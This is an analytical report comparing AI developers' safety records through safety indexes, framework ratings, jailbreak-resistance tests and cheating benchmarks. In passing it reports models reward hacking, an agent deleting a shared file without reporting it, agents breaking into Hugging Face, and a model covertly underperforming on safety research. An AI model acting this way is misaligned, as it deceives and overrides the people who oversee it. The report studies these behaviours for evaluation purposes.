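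But none of this shows that the three leaked anything. A person might use disappearing messages to hide something or simply because they value privacy. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by showing its evidence to an independent reviewer, who wouldn't have to publish any trade secrets.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. But METR was one of the four outside evaluators that OpenAI agreed to give access to in November. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI was trying to end all outside scrutiny, though it doesn't show whether the firings were fair.

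### When staff are free to speak

Outsiders hear more criticism from a company where staff feel free to speak. Suppose 200 people at one company are worried about a launch and 5% say so publicly, while 500 people at another are worried and only 1% do. The public would hear from ten people at the first company and five at the second, although the second has more worried staff.

Hubinger's and Marks's posts, however alarming, therefore count partly in Anthropic's favour, because they suggest that senior staff feel able to criticise the company while working there. Silence from xAI means much less, since its safety team was so small in 2025. If the October firings frighten OpenAI's staff, as the three researchers predict, the company could have fewer public critics next year without becoming any safer.

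More staff sign petitions than resign. Wang guessed that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made up about 8–10% of staff at the frontier companies. But a signatory may want the government to prepare for a slowdown without thinking that their own employer releases models too soon.

An outside body could get better evidence by running the same anonymous survey at every company. The body could ask whether staff had seen a launch go ahead despite an unresolved safety concern, and whether they felt able to object. Companies could also publish how often their safety reviewers ask for a delay and how often they get one. A small part of this information is available for OpenAI, but only because Kolter testified in a lawsuit.

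## Comparing developers' safety records

If frequent releases or a wide range of products made AI less safe, the developers that release most often and offer the widest range would tend to have the worst safety records. Several organisations publish comparisons that could help check this. Some grade companies' stated practices, while others test how models behave, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other.

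### The AI Safety Index

One of the broadest comparisons is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, which covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey, and organized it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in the domains they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

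| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) | 0.88 (D-) | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | No |
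| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but not answering also lowers a company's score, because answering is itself one of the 37 indicators and reviewers had less evidence about the companies that didn't. The institute says it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it can't verify what companies report about themselves. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition in which it didn't answer the survey, which may explain part of the fall.

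Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models well. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of publishing models for anyone to download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no full safety framework.

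Most of the index concerns practices. The domain closest to behaviour is "current harms", which covers results on safety benchmarks and a company's record of serious incidents, along with its policies on privacy and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta in this domain, although Meta scored well above them overall. The evidence predates the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so the scores don't reflect it or the pauses that followed.

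### Ratings of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed only what companies had written down. It scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a lot without inventing anything new.

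No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, which in other industries helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

A high score means a framework contains many of the right commitments. Stelling and colleagues didn't judge how good the commitments were, and they warn that companies may not do what their documents promise. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework and loosened its promise to pause.

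Anthropic's first place in both rankings is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, and used some of the same evidence as that study. Ratings that share indicators and evidence tend to agree even if both are wrong about how a company behaves.

### How hard it is to get past the safeguards

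The UK AI Security Institute tests models' behaviour directly by trying to break their safeguards. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but some took far more work than others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading models, released six months apart, in which experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the other's.

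More capable models weren't much more resistant to attacks. The institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. The data came from a month-long public competition that the institute ran with the AI security company Gray Swan in spring 2025. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attacks on 22 models succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

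The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into building and testing them. So a developer that trains better models quickly can't expect the models' safeguards to improve automatically. But a short schedule doesn't necessarily mean less effort, because a rich company can assign more people to the work.

The institute didn't name the two models. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four named models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while an attacker could bypass those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

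These results don't match the developers' release pace. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models held up, both release a flagship about every ten weeks. xAI is a little faster, while Google is slower if its cheaper Flash models are excluded.

### How often models cheat

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The test puts a model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each scenario five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

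In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

Small differences between these rates mean little, because with only about 125 runs per model, 0.8% corresponds to roughly one run. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it probably overlaps with Astra's. The gap between Astra and Grok is far too large to be due to chance.

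Even a 0.8% cheating rate can matter. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities, it would cheat at least once about 55% of the time.

The ranking changes on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures vulnerability to prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best: attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. A buyer whose agents read many untrusted web pages might reasonably prefer a Gemini 4 model to one that cheats less.

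Gray Swan has possible conflicts of interest. It pays for its public tests under a written policy, but it also sells private tests to developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter has chaired the safety committee at OpenAI, whose model came first. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, and others can check them against the data Gray Swan publishes for each model and environment.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of cheating rates for comparison. It tested nine models on ten kinds of work. Each task makes it clear that the model should do honest work, but also contains a clue to a shortcut. For example, the model has to use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The model can notice the clue without being counted as cheating, as long as it doesn't try to read the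 file.

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 46% and GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Kimi K3 scored 70% and GPT-6 Sol 72%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and a DeepSeek model both scored 75%, and Grok 4.7 cheated most, at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers, has advised xAI, which develops Grok.

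Both tests included Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 was far more honest than the other two in both. The gap between Grok and Gemini Flash was smaller, and which of them did worse depended on the test.

The overall CheatBench score gives each kind of work equal weight, and a different choice of tasks could reverse parts of the ranking. On software engineering alone, both OpenAI models scored 0% and Muse Spark scored 50%, although Muse Spark did better overall. Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of one office-work task but in only 2% of board games.

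A prompt's wording can also affect how often models cheat. In a chess task that Phan and colleagues adapted from earlier research, the original prompt asked models to beat the best chess algorithms. Models cheated much less when the prompt instead asked them to show their ability against other players.

The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It ran each of five models 475 times in its cybersecurity tests. The cheating rates were 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Anthropic's models did slightly better than OpenAI's here, but OpenAI's did better in Gray Swan's test. These were older models, and sampling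 error alone is about ±3 percentage points, so only the larger gaps are probably real.

### Do better practices go with less cheating?

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a developer's places in the two rankings, and n is the number of developers, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

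The table compares the safety index with Gray Swan's cheating rates for four developers:

| Developer | Place in the index | Place for least cheating | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 (Fable 5.2, 4.1%) | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 (GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%) | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 3 (Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0%) | 0 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 (Grok 4.7, 50.9%) | 0 |

The sum of d² is 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. With only four developers, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings give 0.8 or more. The result also depends on which model represents Google. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in place of Gemini 4 Neon, Google drops below xAI and the correlation falls to 0.6.

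Adding Z.ai makes the agreement appear stronger. Its model was one of the four open-weight ones, so its rate is between Gemini 4 Neon's and Grok's. With five developers, the correlation is 0.9, and only five of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation at least that high. But it falls back to 0.6 if Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google.

CheatBench provides a check on the index using different tests. With Fable 5.1 representing Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra representing OpenAI, the original four developers rank in the same order as in the index, a correlation of 1. Adding Meta and DeepSeek lowers the correlation to 0.52, mainly because Meta ranks fourth of the six in the index but cheated least. Using Opus 5.5 for Anthropic instead would raise it to 0.70. Both six-developer correlations are below the roughly 0.83 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

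These correlations are all positive, which is some evidence that companies with better practices on paper also have models that cheat less. They aren't independent, though, because the same few companies appear in each. Cheating is also only one kind of bad behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test, but OpenAI reported in November that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on some safety research.

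### Release pace and the index

The same method can compare the index with release pace. The median time between flagships ranges from seven weeks at Alibaba to 18 at DeepSeek. Mistral has too few recent releases to include, which leaves eight developers. A positive correlation here means that slower developers scored better:

| Models counted | All eight developers | Without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
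| Flagships only | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Flagships, plus Claude Opus alongside Fable, and Gemini Flash | −0.22 | 0.18 |

Someone could choose 0.82 to show that slower developers are safer, or −0.22 to show the opposite, and could defend either choice. There is a decent case for leaving out DeepSeek, which the Future of Life Institute kept in the index even though it had no model in the top ten when the institute selected companies. There is also a decent case for counting Opus and Flash, which are capable models with many users.

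With so few companies to compare, only a very strong relationship could be detected reliably. A study of nine developers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.8, but would probably miss one of 0.3 or 0.4. Release pace could therefore have a moderate effect on safety that comparing today's companies would not reveal.

Release intervals also leave out the wait between the end of training and release, and developers rarely publish enough dates to work this out.

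Product range is harder to compare because there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI and Google cover the most media and came second and third in the index, while DeepSeek and Mistral offer less and came last. However, xAI scored badly even though it has added image editing and companions to its chatbot. If anything, developers with broader ranges have somewhat better scores, but they also tend to be richer.

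### What else differs between developers

Fast developers could have good safety records because they have more money, even if releasing quickly makes them less safe. A rich company can train more models, launch more products and hire more safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic might have good safeguards because they spend heavily on them, and might have even better ones if they released less often. A comparison that ignores spending can't separate the effect of money from the effect of release pace.

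Capability could have the opposite effect. Phan and colleagues found that older models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks, even when they found an opportunity. In the hospital-robot tests of 72 models, by contrast, newer models generally followed fewer harmful instructions. Models may be getting better at refusing harmful requests but less honest in their work on difficult tasks. If the fastest developers also have the most capable models, researchers could blame their pace for cheating that comes from capability or the training behind it.

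Safety can also affect release pace. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in tests, which lengthened the gap between its flagship releases. A simple comparison would count this as a slow release following poor safety results, even though the delay protected customers.

The number of users matters most for counts of incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell think the rise shows that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. That may be true, but the counts would also rise if more people used AI or if journalists reported more of its failures. Recorded incidents increased by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If AI use doubled over the same period, recorded incidents per use fell by about 22%.

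Williams and Scurrell also consider the counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and laws require reports only above a high threshold. The yearly totals also don't compare developers. Their cases include a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and a deepfake video call that led a finance employee to transfer $25 million. The voice assistant's maker is plainly responsible for its answer, but it is much less clear which company's record should include the fraud.

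A company's public record depends on three things:

public incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share that become public

Suppose one company's product is used a billion times and has one incident per ten million uses, and half of its incidents become public. Another company's product is used 100 million times and has one incident per two million uses, but only a tenth become public. The first company would have 50 public incidents and the second would have five, even though the second company's product is five times as dangerous per use.

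Anthropic found the best-known incidents, its three break-ins, by searching its own test runs, and then published them. A developer that had never searched could have an empty record. Counting public incidents would therefore penalise Anthropic for searching and discourage other companies from doing so.

### Differences within one company

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. That gap of almost 55 points is larger than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. Google's leadership, safety framework and index score can't explain the difference, because both models share them.

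Scores also vary widely among Anthropic's models and among OpenAI's. On CheatBench, Opus 5.5 scored 11% and Fable 5.1 scored 46%, even though Anthropic released them within about three weeks of each other. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% and GPT-6 Sol scored 72%. A company's average release interval doesn't explain these gaps either, because it is the same for all its models.

The causes probably lie in how a company trains and tests each model. A cheaper model may get less safety training, or a newer one may benefit from better methods. Anthropic's Opus line gives some evidence that new methods help, since Gray Swan's cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, released about two months later. Frequent releases got that improvement to customers quickly, but the same schedule had also produced the model with the higher cheating rate.

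A developer's reputation is a poor guide for buyers choosing a particular model. Google came third in the index, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any other model in Gray Swan's test.

### The data that a real test would need

Researchers would learn more by comparing individual models than by comparing companies. For each model, they would need to know when training ended, when staff began using it and when the public got access. They would also need the hours of testing at each stage, the number of uses inside and outside the company, and the media, tools, kinds of autonomy and user groups the model covered. Developers probably have most of this information, but they publish little of it.

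The researchers could then compare the models each developer tested briefly with those it tested for longer. Comparing models from the same company removes much of the effect of differences in wealth and culture between companies. As with drug approvals, though, the riskiest cases may get the longest review, so the most useful models to study would be those a company hurried in response to a rival.

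This would take many models, because a study needs about 85 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. If nine developers each released a flagship model every ten weeks, they would produce 85 in just under two years. The study would take longer in practice, because models from the same company resemble one another and so provide less information than unrelated ones.

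The same evaluator should also run the same tests on every model, keeping some tests secret so that developers can't train for them. The researchers should decide in advance which models to include, since switching one Google model changed the correlation from 0.8 to 0.6. OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent for shared testing in summer 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Rivals have an interest in the outcome, though, so an outside organisation would be better suited to running a regular comparison.

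An auditor could make incident records comparable by searching the same number of randomly chosen runs at each company with the same tools. The samples have to be large because serious incidents are rare. At the rate Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests, 100,000 runs would contain about four with unauthorised access. A company with twice that rate would have about eight, and the difference could easily be chance. With a million runs each, the numbers would be about 43 and 85, a difference much less likely to be chance. The auditor could publish the rates without revealing trade secrets.

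Studying capability breadth requires a slightly different design, because companies add media and tools at different times. Researchers could measure harm before and after one developer adds a capability, and compare the change with that at a similar developer that doesn't add it. Suppose harmful outputs rise from 10 to 40 per million requests at a company that introduces image editing, and from 10 to 15 at a company that doesn't. If the two companies would otherwise have changed in the same way, image editing would account for about 25 of the 30 extra harmful outputs per million requests. To separate the effect of the capability from the effect of its safeguards, researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several companies, including some that added strong safeguards from the start.
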